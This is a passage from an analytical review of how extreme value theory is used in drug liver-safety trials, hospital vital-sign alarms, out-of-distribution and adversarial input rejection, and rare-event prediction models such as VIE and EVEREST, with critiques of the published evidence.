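They describe this as "statistical evidence of ordered tail dependence across doses" and as a signal of altered liver behaviour. That claims too much. The ordering was the null hypothesis, and a small trial fails to reject many false hypotheses. The ordering also allows equality, so a harmless drug with the same weak dependence at every dose would usually pass the test. The result is therefore equally compatible with a toxic drug and with one that doesn't affect the link between ALT and bilirubin. A more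 informative test would take equal dependence at all doses as the null hypothesis and look for evidence of an increase. The unconstrained fit gives some support for the ordering. Its median curves fell into the expected order at high ALT levels, though the upper and lower curves mostly did not.

Papastathopoulos and Tawn simulated 200,000 patients for each dose. The constraint lowered the estimated probability of joint elevation at every dose. The estimates were still slightly higher than Southworth and Heffernan's, possibly because the new analysis also modelled the tail of the baseline readings, but they were of the same order of magnitude. Modelling that tail is sensible whether or not one accepts the ordering, because trials often exclude people with poor liver readings (two of the main rosiglitazone trials excluded anyone above 2.5 times the limit), and doctors later prescribe the drug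 to such people.

However, the authors conclude that extrapolation to the region that defines Hy's Law is "not feasible" with so few patients and only six weeks of treatment. The reported tests set v at 5 on the Laplace scale, a level that about two of the 606 patients would be expected to exceed. Beyond that level, the order of the doses depends almost entirely on the assumption.

The assumed ordering by dose may not hold for idiosyncratic liver reactions, the unpredictable kind that affect a few susceptible people. The European Medicines Agency describes these as rare and "most often dose-independent". If susceptibility matters more than dose, a dangerous drug need not produce any ordering. However, the study of the 1.2-point ALT signal found that a drug's daily dose improved its predictions, and Misbin thought rosiglitazone safer than troglitazone mainly because patients took far less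 of it. But both compare different drugs, while the constraint concerns doses of one drug. Papastathopoulos and Tawn also note that a badly damaged liver may have no ALT left to release, so ALT falls while bilirubin stays high, and the ordering could then fail in the sickest patients.

### What trials use

These methods had an audience in the drug industry. AstraZeneca supported both the software and Papastathopoulos's research, and Southworth and Heffernan presented their two papers to a journal club of PSI (2013), an association of statisticians in the industry. The free *texmex* package includes code for a joint analysis of all four liver measurements. The code begins by deleting a patient whose alkaline phosphatase was recorded as 1 or less, which shows that outliers still need checking by hand.

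Even so, tail models do not appear to have entered routine practice. In 2025 Hy's Law was still central to liver safety assessment in trials. Programmers expressed ALT, bilirubin and alkaline phosphatase as multiples of their upper limits of normal, flagged patients who crossed fixed thresholds, and left the decision about stopping to a safety team. The usual display is a scatter plot of each patient's highest ALT and highest bilirubin, with lines at 3 times the upper limit for ALT and 2 times for bilirubin. Reviewers then read the histories of the patients who exceed both.

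Doctors can use fixed limits to decide when a particular patient should stop treatment. A return level does not give them that information, so fixed limits would keep this advantage even if the statistical model improved. *Monitoring liver safety in drug development*, an account of GlaxoSmithKline's system, describes strict stopping limits for healthy volunteers, who gain nothing from the drug. The limits for patients in later trials were slightly higher, partly so that investigators could see whether the liver adapted.

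Stopping rules also change the data that a tail model would use. If investigators stop the drug when ALT reaches 8 times the upper limit of normal, some patients who would have reached 30 times never do. A model fitted to these data therefore underestimates how often very high levels would occur in patients who aren't tested every few weeks. Fixed limits could still protect individuals during the trial, while a tail model estimates, before approval, how often patients on each dose would cross a dangerous level. That estimate would need to account for the stopping rules.

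## Alarms on hospital patients' vital signs

Hospital wards, like drug trials, rely on fixed limits. A bedside monitor typically sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses its limit. Many of these alarms are false, because a sensor has slipped, the patient has turned over, or the reading is unusual but harmless. Hugueny, Clifton and Tarassenko write in *Probabilistic patient monitoring using extreme value theory* that false alarms are so common that staff typically ignore the monitors.

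Staff can reduce the number of alarms by loosening the limits or adding a delay. In *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, a pilot trial on two surgical wards, the limits were an oxygen saturation of 90% or less and a heart rate of 50 or less or 130 or more. The system waited 30 seconds before paging a nurse, which removes brief artefacts. But looser limits also miss some patients who need help, and separate limits for each sign don't account for combinations of signs, however carefully staff tune them.

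### Modelling normal readings

A classifier trained on examples of stable and deteriorating patients could account for combinations, but examples of deterioration are scarce and differ from one another, since a patient who is bleeding doesn't look like one whose lungs are failing. Novelty detection avoids this problem by using only normal examples. The analyst fits a probability distribution, the "model of normality", to readings from stable patients, and the system flags any new reading with a very low probability density under this model.

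Failing lungs show why combinations matter. As blood oxygen falls, the body tries to compensate by breathing faster, so a slightly high breathing rate together with slightly low oxygen can be more alarming than one large reading. Suppose that the two signs follow a normal distribution in stable patients, with a correlation ρ of 0.5 (an invented figure). If breathing is a standard deviations from its mean and oxygen is b from its own, the density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where

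d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

A patient whose breathing is 3 standard deviations above average and whose oxygen is average has d² = 12. A patient whose breathing is 2 standard deviations above average and whose oxygen is 2 below has d² = 16. The density for the second patient is about one seventh of that for the first, but an alarm set at 3 standard deviations would not go off for either of the second patient's signs. If that patient's oxygen were 2 standard deviations above average instead of 2 below, d² would be only 5.3 and the density would be about 200 times greater.

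Engineers at Oxford built an alarm system called BioSign on this principle, and a company later sold it as Visensia. It combines up to five vital signs into an index from 0 to 5 and alerts staff when the index exceeds 3. *Visensia for early detection of deteriorating vital signs in adults in hospital* (2015), a briefing from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, explains that an alert means one sign has moved by about 3 standard deviations, or two or more have moved by less. The software can also delay an alert until the index has been high for four minutes out of five.

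### Reducing four signs to one number

Like most fitted models, a model of normal vital signs mainly reflects ordinary readings, but an alarm depends on how well the model fits the rare readings in the tail of the distribution. In *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013) tried to correct this by modelling the tail directly.

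They started from the BioSign model of heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and systolic blood pressure. It is a mixture of 400 Gaussian (bell-shaped) components, fitted to about 3,500 hours of readings from 150 stable patients in high-risk groups at Oxford's hospitals. BioSign's designers had chosen its alarm threshold by minimising errors on separate normal and abnormal data.

The generalised Pareto distribution describes the excesses of one quantity, and a set of four readings has no single direction in which it is "large". The method that Southworth and Heffernan used for ALT and bilirubin models the dependence between measurements, but this becomes impractical when there are many of them, as in a jet engine with 50 or more sensors. Clifton and colleagues instead replaced each set of readings x with its density under the model, y = f(x). They then studied the distribution

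G(y) = Pr(f(X) ≤ y)

which gives the probability that a random set of readings is at least as improbable as one with density y. The extremes are now simply the smallest values of y, whatever the number of vital signs. A very high heart rate gives a small y, and so does an odd combination of moderate readings.

The rest is an ordinary threshold analysis, except that it models readings below a low density threshold, u, instead of values above a high one. The generalised Pareto distribution describes the shortfalls u − y of these readings. Clifton and colleagues set u at BioSign's existing alarm threshold, which cuts off the least probable 1.5% of the model's distribution. Three of the signs are recorded about every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day. If the model were exactly right, a stable patient would therefore spend about 22 minutes a day beyond the alarm threshold. Distinguishing harmless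 readings from dangerous ones in that region could prevent many false alarms.

### Stable and deteriorating patients beyond the threshold

The test data came from Pittsburgh, where BioSign had recorded over 18,000 hours of vital signs from 332 high-risk patients. Hravnak, Edwards and colleagues (2008), in *Defining the Incidence of Cardiorespiratory Instability in Patients in Step-down Units*, describe the setting, a 24-bed unit for patients who need more care than an ordinary ward provides but less than intensive care. Clinical experts labelled about 43 hours, from 44 patients, as abnormal. Another 16,000 hours came from patients who had no abnormal event. The remaining hours, roughly 2,000, apparently came from patients who did have an abnormal event, but outside the periods labelled abnormal. They would include the time leading up to each event, which an early warning has to recognise.

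Clifton and colleagues first checked whether the model of normality was accurate in its tail. They simulated a million readings from the model and compared those below the threshold with the stable patients' real readings below it. The two distributions differed clearly, so an alarm probability calculated from the model alone would be wrong. They attribute the mismatch to the model being fitted to the bulk of the data. That is plausible, but the model was built from Oxford patients and the readings came from Pittsburgh, so some of the mismatch may reflect the change of hospital. A comparison on new Oxford patients would have separated the two explanations.

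Beyond the threshold, stable patients' readings had a different distribution from those of deteriorating patients. BioSign would treat all these readings as abnormal, so Clifton and colleagues suggest that a second test in this region might distinguish the two groups. They report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for such a test.

Two distributions can differ clearly and still overlap too much for a useful alarm, particularly when one group is so rare. With these data, a detector that flagged 80% of the abnormal hours and only 1% of the stable ones would flag about 34 abnormal hours and 160 stable ones, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. The fitted curve also departed from the stable patients' readings at the most extreme values. Clifton and colleagues regard this as normal for a tail fit, but an alarm designed to separate harmless extremes from dangerous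 ones would rely on those values.

The readings were not independent either. Clifton and colleagues counted records, meaning readings less probable than every earlier one. Among n independent readings the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

whatever their distribution. In the stable patients' data, the 20th record occurred at a point where independent readings would have produced 12.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. One likely reason is that a patient whose condition drifts can set several records in a row. Blood pressure adds to the dependence, because the monitors measured it only about every 30 minutes and the researchers filled in the values between.

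The authors conclude that the method is robust to this dependence, since the generalised Pareto curve still fits most of the tail. The curve's form is robust, but standard errors that assume independence are much too small, because the nearly three million readings in the 16,000 stable hours come from fewer than 300 patients. Dependence also determines whether 65 improbable readings in a day amount to 65 separate alarms or one long one. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *An Extreme Function Theory for Novelty Detection*, took a more promising approach by judging whole time series instead of individual readings.

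### Do the shape estimates make sense?

A density cannot be negative, so no shortfall can exceed u. The fitted tail should therefore end at exactly u, which requires a negative shape ξ and a scale of σ = |ξ|u. Any negative ξ gives a bounded tail, as *Introduction to Extreme Seeking Entropy*, another work on novelty detection, correctly states, so Clifton and colleagues are too strict in requiring ξ to be −0.5 or lower. Clifton and colleagues' estimates of ξ are close to 0 over most thresholds, which is inconsistent with their own condition and hard to reconcile with the data.

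If the tail ends at u, the average shortfall is

σ/(1 − ξ) = u|ξ|/(1 + |ξ|)

With ξ = −0.05 this is about 5% of u, so nearly all the improbable readings would be just below the threshold. But the paper's plot has a second peak far from the threshold, which the paper attributes to long periods of severe derangement. Letting σ vary freely does not help, because a nearly exponential tail would then extend to negative densities, which are impossible.

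A Gaussian model also implies a shape well below 0. In four dimensions, the share of readings whose density is below a fraction v of the peak is v(1 − ln v). For the lowest 1.5% of readings, the average shortfall below the threshold u is then about 53% of u, which corresponds to a shape near −1.15. As the threshold falls, the shape approaches −1, and a mixture of Gaussians has the same limit. Real patients need not follow the model, but a cluster of readings near zero density would push the shape further below −1, away from 0. The mean-excess plot is also evidence against a shape near 0, since it would then be almost flat, whereas Clifton and colleagues report a linear decrease.

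A shape near 0 would be natural for the novelty score −ln y, which BioSign uses, because G(y) shrinks roughly in proportion to y and so gives the score a roughly exponential tail. The logarithm also spreads out the worst readings, whose densities are crowded just above zero. Fitting the tail on that scale might have been better, but the paper describes a fit to the densities themselves, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The difference between stable and deteriorating patients doesn't depend on the fit, since it is visible in the raw data. But the published shape estimates are not a reliable basis for calculating how often an alarm would sound.

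### Results on the wards

Clifton and colleagues describe BioSign as having proved successful at reducing deterioration in the Pittsburgh trial. The clinical evidence is more mixed than that.

Researchers in Oxford ran a randomised trial with about 400 high-risk medical and surgical patients. Within 96 hours, 56% of the continuously monitored patients and 58% of the others had a major event, such as an urgent call to staff, a move to a higher level of care, cardiac arrest or death (p = 0.76). BioSign only recorded the vital signs and did not alert the nurses, so this comparison is not a fair test of the alarm. The recordings do give some idea of how well it would have worked. NICE reports that the recorded abnormalities predicted major events with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 52%. If these figures apply to patients, those who triggered an alert would have had only about a 63%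 chance of a major event, compared with 56% for all monitored patients.

Two senior clinicians reviewed 690 changes from normal to abnormal and judged 652 of them (94%) to be genuine. Most alerts would therefore have reflected a real change in the patient's body rather than a faulty reading, though the change often led to nothing serious. Better sensors cannot remove these false alarms, but a better model of extreme readings might, if the harmless ones differ enough from the dangerous ones.

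In Pittsburgh, staff did respond to the alerts. *Cardiorespiratory instability before and after implementing an integrated monitoring system* (Hravnak, DeVita and colleagues, 2011) compared eight weeks in which the index was hidden with a later eight weeks in which nurses followed a set procedure after each alert. Patients' average time unstable fell from 57 to 25 minutes per admission (p = 0.007). The share of admissions with serious and persistent instability fell from 20% to 15%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). The patients were not randomised, and nurses and doctors received extra training in the 16 weeks between the two periods. NICE warns that such changes in care may account for some of the improvement.

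The index rose before the patient became unstable in 80% of cases, by 9.4 minutes on average, which is long enough for a nurse to reach the bedside but too short for much else. At the alert threshold used, its sensitivity was 70.5% and its specificity was 71%. Both figures may understate its value, because the researchers defined instability by limits on single signs, such as a heart rate above 140 or an oxygen saturation below 85%. When the index rose because of a dangerous combination of signs but no single sign crossed its limit, they counted a false alarm. The study therefore could not show whether the index detects such combinations, which is its main purpose.

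Some evidence suggests that the index could give a longer warning. NICE summarises a comparison of 61 intensive care patients who had a cardiac arrest with 729 who did not. The index was similar in both groups 24 hours before the arrest, but was higher in the arrest group from 10 hours before. However, this is a difference between groups, and a threshold low enough to catch arrests that early might trigger a great many alerts in the patients who had no arrest.

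The number of alerts matters because nurses have to answer them. According to the systematic review *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, the Pittsburgh system produced about one alert per patient per day, or 24 a day on a full unit. The review also lists two larger studies in which serious adverse events fell after continuous monitoring began. In one, with 4 alerts per patient per day, they fell from 0.34% to 0.12% of patients. In the other, with 0.03 alerts per bed per day, they fell from 0.63% to 0.09%. The improvements were similar although the alert rates differed more than a hundredfold, so the number of alerts alone is a poor measure of a system's worth. The share of alerts that led a nurse or doctor to do something useful would be more informative. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US government, recommends well-chosen thresholds, short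 delays and messages sent only to the clinician responsible, none of which requires a new statistical model.

Improvements reported in before-and-after studies also often fail to appear in stricter tests. *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems*, a 2019 review of warning systems for children in hospital, found a few uncontrolled before-and-after studies that reported fewer arrests of particular kinds. Seven other studies, including a high-quality cluster randomised trial, found no change in arrest rates. Researchers still use the weaker design. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, published in January 2025, compares arrests in a 24-bed children's intensive care unit in Virginia before and after staff began to see a risk estimate updated every 15 minutes. Such a study can include every admission over several years,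 but it cannot separate the effect of the display from the effects of other changes in care over the same period.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

Novelty detection can also protect an algorithm from inputs it was not built for. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will label any picture as one of the ten, even a picture of something else, which researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An adversarial input is a familiar image that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, use extreme value theory to decide when a classifier should reject an input.

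Their method, SPADE, uses the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it chooses a class. Images of the same class usually lie close together in this space. For every training image, SPADE measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class, and it fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest distances in each class. For a new image, the classifier proposes a class and SPADE measures the distance to that class's training images. The classifier abstains if this distance exceeds the class's limit, a high quantile of the fitted distribution that genuine members of the class exceed with probability τ. Each class has its own limit because some classes are more spread out than others.

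The word "provably" in the title refers mainly to a theorem about adversarial inputs. It assumes that the representation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size ε in the image moves its representation by at most Kε. It also assumes that the attacker starts from a training image of class c and alters it by less than ε, so that the classifier assigns it to another class c′. Let q be the abstention limit for c′, and let m be a distance that separates training images of the two classes with probability 1 − τ. If the classifier does not abstain, the altered image lies within q of a training image of class c′ and within Kε of its own original. The two training images are then at most Kε + q apart. They are also at least m apart with probability 1 − τ, so

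ε ≥ (m − q)/K

An attack smaller than this bound should therefore make the classifier abstain with probability at least 1 − τ, but larger attacks may succeed. In an invented example with m = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the bound is 0.02 when K = 10 but only 0.0002 when K = 1,000, which is smaller than any attack in the paper's experiments. Atienza and colleagues report that the bound is positive in practice, but it could still be too small to be useful.

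There are also reasons to doubt the probability in the theorem. It is based on the assumption that the original image is typical of its class, but a sensible attacker would choose one that already lies near another class. Any error in the fitted tails carries over to the probability, which also does not cover altered versions of images outside the training set. The guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs is nearly true by definition, because an input is defined as out-of-distribution if its distance is extreme, and SPADE rejects inputs on the same basis. SPADE will therefore accept a strange image that lies near a familiar class.

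The experiments used standard image collections and no medical data. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, SPADE's AUC ranged from 62% for unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training classes to 96% for pictures of textures. A simpler detector that uses the raw distance to the nearest neighbours did slightly better on four of the five test sets. The extreme value step did not improve accuracy here, perhaps because each fitted tail uses only the images of one class. But when the researchers kept only a small fraction of the training images, SPADE's performance remained stable while the simpler detector's became much worse.

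For adversarial images, SPADE had the highest average AUC of the methods compared, at 86.1% and 84.5% on two smaller collections, but it led the nearest-neighbour detector by less than one percentage point on both. To catch 95% of the altered images, it rejected 54% of the genuine ones on the first collection and 53% on the second. The attack was basic and was not designed to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better. A hospital could hardly use a classifier that rejected half of its ordinary scans, and staff would soon learn to override it, just as they ignore monitors that sound too often.

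## Predicting rare, severe outcomes from patient data

A novelty detector learns only from stable patients. A hospital with enough past records can instead train a model on outcomes to estimate each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care. Such models often score well on records held back for testing, but those records include few patients in extreme states. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, constructed artificial patients to test how the models behave in those states.

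### Artificial patients in extreme states

The main task was to predict, from 48 hours of intensive care data, whether a patient would die in hospital. The team, led from Virginia Tech, trained models on 21,139 records from MIMIC-III, a public database in which 13.2% of the patients used had died in hospital. The researchers took the records of a few survivors with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into dangerous ranges, staying between the lowest and highest values in the data. This gave 177,507 test cases. Most had six abnormal vital signs, and in 12 cases one or three signs worsened gradually over the 48 hours.

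A model passed a test if the risk of death it estimated exceeded its alert threshold, about 0.22. The table gives the results for a logistic regression, an LSTM (a neural network that reads the measurements hour by hour) and a variant that processes each measurement separately before combining them.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
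| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

Neither neural network responded to dangerously slow breathing or to abnormal blood glucose. A transformer, a newer kind of network, did better but still missed slow breathing and high fever. The logistic regression adds up weighted readings, so its risk estimate can only rise or only fall as a vital sign increases, even though very low and very high values are both dangerous. Pias and colleagues also blame the training data, in which most readings are close to normal and each vital sign has a similar distribution in patients who died and patients who lived.

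In the paper's headline result, the models missed 66% of the injuries. Virginia Tech's press announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, turned this into a claim that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the models were used. The study can't support that claim because nearly all its cases are variations on the records of five people, not a sample of hospital patients. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the researchers labelled the other 177,489 as deaths or survivals using published normal ranges. Many real patients with one abnormal reading survive, partly because staff treat them, and a model trained on outcomes estimates the risk that remains after treatment. A low risk estimate for a patient with abnormal glucose might therefore be correct.

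The 12 cases of gradual deterioration are weak evidence for another reason. The researchers made them by following the LSTM's own gradients from a healthy record towards the point where its prediction changes. The LSTM's average predicted risk for the cases it detected was 0.22 or 0.23, right at the threshold, so a slightly different stopping point could have changed its score greatly.

Comparisons between cases are more convincing because they don't depend on the labels. When all six vital signs were dangerously high, the logistic regression gave every case a lower risk than the healthy patient it was based on. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with a moderate brain injury and 0.01 to a patient whose only difference was a worse motor response. Treatment is not a plausible explanation for errors like these.

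Pias and colleagues suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that patients with obviously dangerous readings never reach the model. Hospitals already have such rules in their alarm limits. The model would still make errors, but the rules would stop the worst of them from affecting patients who are plainly in danger.

### Accuracy when the outcome is rare

About one in eight patients in the mortality data died. Many severe outcomes are far rarer, and for these a model can classify most patients correctly and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose an outcome affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a model has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the patients who will have the outcome) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the others unflagged). Among 100,000 patients, 100 will have the outcome, and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 people, so only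 90 of its 5,085 alerts (1.8%) are correct.

In general, if a share π of patients has the outcome, the share of alerts that are correct is

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

This share is the positive predictive value. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 99.91% for half the alerts to be correct. Accuracy doesn't measure how many alerts are correct. The model above is right about 95.0% of patients, while a model that never raises an alert is right about 99.9%.

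The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients and doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, therefore recommends reporting the positive predictive value, the number of alerts per specimen and the resulting staff workload. For every 1,000 patients in the example, staff would have to check about 51 alerts to find one patient at risk.

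*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) sets out what a sound test of a rare-event model needs. Its three case studies come from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after a drug reaches the market. They are a set of rules that finds reports about pregnancy, a system that detects duplicate reports, and a language model that removes people's names.

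They warn about test sets with an unrealistic balance of classes. If half the patients in a test set have the outcome, 95% of the alerts from the model above are correct, against 1.8% in actual use. Testers have a good reason to add positive cases, because measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 of them, and finding that many in a random sample would take 140,000 patients. Testers can safely do this as long as they calculate the positive predictive value from the real prevalence.

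Norén and colleagues also warn against test sets without difficult positive cases. If testers collect reports about pregnancy by searching for the word "pregnant", a rule that searches for the same word will find them all. The testers then can't tell whether the rule would find a report that mentions only a scan at 20 weeks. Norén and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine individual cases in a structured way as well as calculate statistics. Pias and colleagues' artificial patients serve a similar purpose, though real difficult cases would be better evidence.

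The last requirement is a target that reflects how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is r times as bad as a false alert, and the model's probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to raise an alert whenever the estimated risk exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 20, that threshold is 4.8%. The model in the example could reasonably be used by a hospital that would accept 55 false alerts for each case it finds, but not by one that would accept only ten.

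### Reweighting, resampling and worst-group training

The standard remedy for a rare outcome is to make it count for more in training. With reweighting, the loss on each patient who had the outcome is multiplied by a weight w. Consider a group of similar patients whose true risk is p. Minimising the weighted version of the usual logarithmic loss leads the model to predict a risk q for them, where

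q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds by w, so if p is 0.001 and w is 999, the model predicts q = 0.5. A flexible model with plenty of data therefore ranks patients as before, and an analyst could get the same alerts as q above 0.5 by training without the weight and lowering the threshold to 1/(1 + w). Reweighting makes a real difference to the alerts only when the model is too simple, or the data too few, to fit every group of patients well. In that case, it shifts the fit towards the patients who had the outcome. Reweighting also leaves the predicted risks far too high, so somebody has to convert them back before a doctor reads them as probabilities.

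Resampling works in much the same way. Repeating each positive case ten times has the same average effect as a weight of ten, and discarding negative cases loses information. A more elaborate method, SMOTE, creates new positive cases by picking points on the line between two similar existing ones, so a new case can never be more extreme than both of the originals. Pias and colleagues retrained their models with SMOTE, with a related method and with reweighting, but the new models mostly responded to dangerous readings no better than the old ones, and sometimes worse. SMOTE's inability to create more extreme cases helps to explain this result.

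Other methods change the weights during training. Focal loss multiplies the loss on a positive case by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the predicted risk. With γ = 2, a positive case with a predicted risk of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a predicted risk of 0.1 gets 0.81. Training then concentrates on the cases the model predicts poorly, which unfortunately include any mislabelled ones.

Worst-group training minimizes the average loss in whichever group of patients has the highest, instead of the average over all patients. The analyst chooses the groups, such as age bands or hospitals. Suppose that one model has an average loss of 0.10 on 9,500 younger patients and 0.50 on 500 older ones, and that a second model has 0.15 and 0.25. Ordinary training selects the first model, because its overall loss is lower (0.12 against 0.155). Worst-group training selects the second, because its highest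 group loss is 0.25 rather than 0.50. In practice, the software gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses after every step and trains on the weighted total.

This method can improve predictions for a neglected group, but only if the analyst knows which groups matter and has their labels. A large network may also fit the training data so closely that every group's loss is near zero, which leaves nothing to rebalance. The method still averages within each group, so one disastrous error among 500 older patients can be hidden in their average, just as it would be in the whole population's.

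### Giving hidden variables a heavy tail

In *Variational Disentanglement for Rare Event Modeling*, Xiu, Tao and colleagues (2020) proposed a classifier called VIE that, unlike these remedies, uses extreme value theory. They hypothesised that rare events occur when some unobserved factor, such as the severity of an inflammation, takes an extreme value. VIE is designed to learn such factors from patients' records.

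A neural network, the encoder, converts a patient's record x into a probability distribution over several hidden variables z. Training pushes each of these variables towards a fixed overall form, the prior. Up to its 99th percentile the prior is a standard normal distribution, and beyond that point, u = 2.33, it has a generalised Pareto tail:

Pr(z > u + t) = 0.01 × (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Under a normal distribution, a value above 4 occurs in about one in 31,600 patients. Under a heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 (invented values), it occurs in one in 1,500. Xiu and colleagues argue that a normal tail would put the sickest patients in a narrow range, where the model could only estimate their average risk. They argue that a heavy tail spreads these patients out, which lets the estimated risk rise gradually.

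A second network, the decoder, turns the hidden variables into a risk. Each variable passes through its own function H_j, which can only increase, and the model adds up the results with weights α_j:

Pr(event) = 1 − exp(−e^H), where H = γ + Σ α_j H_j(z_j)

High values of the variable promote the event if its weight is positive and prevent it if the weight is negative. Because the functions are one-dimensional and cannot change direction, the model needs fewer events to fit them. The risk formula can be read as the chance of at least one event when events arrive at random at an average rate of e^H.

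Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes departures from the prior, with one penalty for each patient's distribution over z and another for the hidden values of all patients together. An encoder that produced only normal distributions would fit a heavy tail badly, so VIE passes the encoder's output through a series of transformations that can stretch it.

Xiu and colleagues tested VIE on four sets of records. Two came from Duke University's hospitals and covered 25,315 people with COVID-19 and 67,655 inpatients. The other two covered 68,082 breast cancer patients from SEER, a US cancer registry, and 5,026 participants in a study of sleep and heart disease. They kept a fifth of each set for the final test. The table gives six of the nine prediction tasks. Its last two columns show the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average share of alerts that are correct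 as the threshold is lowered to catch more events. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the event rate.

| Task | Event rate | AUC, VIE | AUC, best alternative | AUPRC, VIE | AUPRC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, death | 2.6% | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.268 | 0.238 |
| COVID-19, death or ventilator | 8% | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.535 | 0.542 |
| Inpatients, 12 hours | about 1% | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
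| Inpatients, 168 hours | about 5% | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.240 | 0.221 |
| Breast cancer, 3 months | about 1% | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.189 | 0.177 |
| Sleep study, 600 days | 5% | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.196 | 0.182 |

The alternatives to VIE included a penalised logistic regression, an ordinary network with resampling and reweighting, focal loss and two other methods that give rare events more influence. VIE had the highest AUC in all nine tasks and the highest AUPRC in eight. Focal loss and another weighting method were often worse than the penalised regression. A detector that treats events as outliers did worst in most of the tasks where it was tried, with an AUC of 0.633 for inpatients at 12 hours. Looking for unusual patients is evidently not enough to identify those about to deteriorate, which is a problem for unsupervised alarms too.

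VIE's lead is consistent but small. The COVID-19 test set would have contained about 130 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the lead. Comparing methods on the same patients is more precise than these standard errors suggest. Xiu and colleagues say that VIE's advantage is greater when events are rarer, but this is hard to see in their results. The largest gain in AUC was in the sleep study, where 5% of participants had an event, and one of the smallest was for breast cancer at three months.

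It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the Pareto tail. The researchers removed parts of the method in turn, using simulated patients with a 1% event rate. With 10,000 patients, the full method had an AUC of 0.697, and a standard model with no Pareto tail had 0.682. Three partial versions that kept the Pareto tail had 0.551, 0.599 and 0.668, all below the standard model. The Pareto tail evidently works only in combination with the other components. But no version combined those components with a normal tail, so the experiment can't show whether they would work without the Pareto tail.

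### A Pareto penalty on the model's scores

Later researchers have put the generalised Pareto distribution in other parts of a network. In *EVEREST*, Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček (2026) used it to shape a classifier's scores. They tested their model on solar flares and industrial valves, not patients, but present it as a general method for rare events.

The solar model uses nine magnetic measurements from a region of the Sun over a short window to predict whether a flare of at least a given class will follow within 24, 48 or 72 hours. During training, it compares the scores in each batch before converting them to probabilities. A small extra output, or head, predicts the scale and shape of a generalised Pareto distribution for the amounts by which the top 10% of scores exceed the 90th percentile. A poor fit adds to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1 compared with 0.8 for the main classification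 loss. After training, the model makes predictions without the head.

The main measure was the true skill statistic (TSS), which is the sensitivity minus the share of non-events that trigger an alert. For the rarest flares (class M5 or above) at 72 hours, EVEREST had a TSS of 0.966, compared with 0.729 for the best published alternative. Removing the Pareto head lowered the TSS by 0.285. On its face, this supports a tail model much more strongly than anything in the work of Xiu and colleagues.

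The TSS scores in the paper's abstract, 0.966 to 0.973, are for class C flares, which were not rare, since they followed about two thirds of the test windows. For M5 flares, only 104 of the 71,729 test windows were positive. If a window starts every 12 minutes, as the spacing of the measurements suggests, a single flare could account for all 104. A TSS of 0.966 is also compatible with many false alarms. A model that predicted M5 flares with 98% sensitivity and gave false alerts in 1.4% of the other windows would get that score, but about nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong.

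The paper's claim of strong calibration is also doubtful. On the M5 task at 72 hours, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.016 on average. Only 0.15% of the windows were positive, so a forecast of zero every time would have differed by just 0.0015. The best alert threshold also suggests poor calibration. With missed flares weighted 20 times as heavily as false alerts, accurate probabilities would put that threshold near 0.05, but the researchers found it at 0.24.

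It is also unclear whether the Pareto head helps because of the shape it gives to the tail. Removing another head, which predicts the same yes-or-no label a second time, lowered the TSS by 0.650. A redundant output should matter that much only if training is unstable and any additional loss steadies it. Changing the weight of the Pareto term over a wide range made little difference, which also suggests a general stabilising effect. A fairer comparison would replace the Pareto term with a simple penalty on large scores.

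### Learning from extreme inputs

In the intensive care data, the patients' readings were rare but death was not, since 13% of patients died. Clémençon and Sabourin describe a method for this situation that trains the classifier only on patients with extreme readings.

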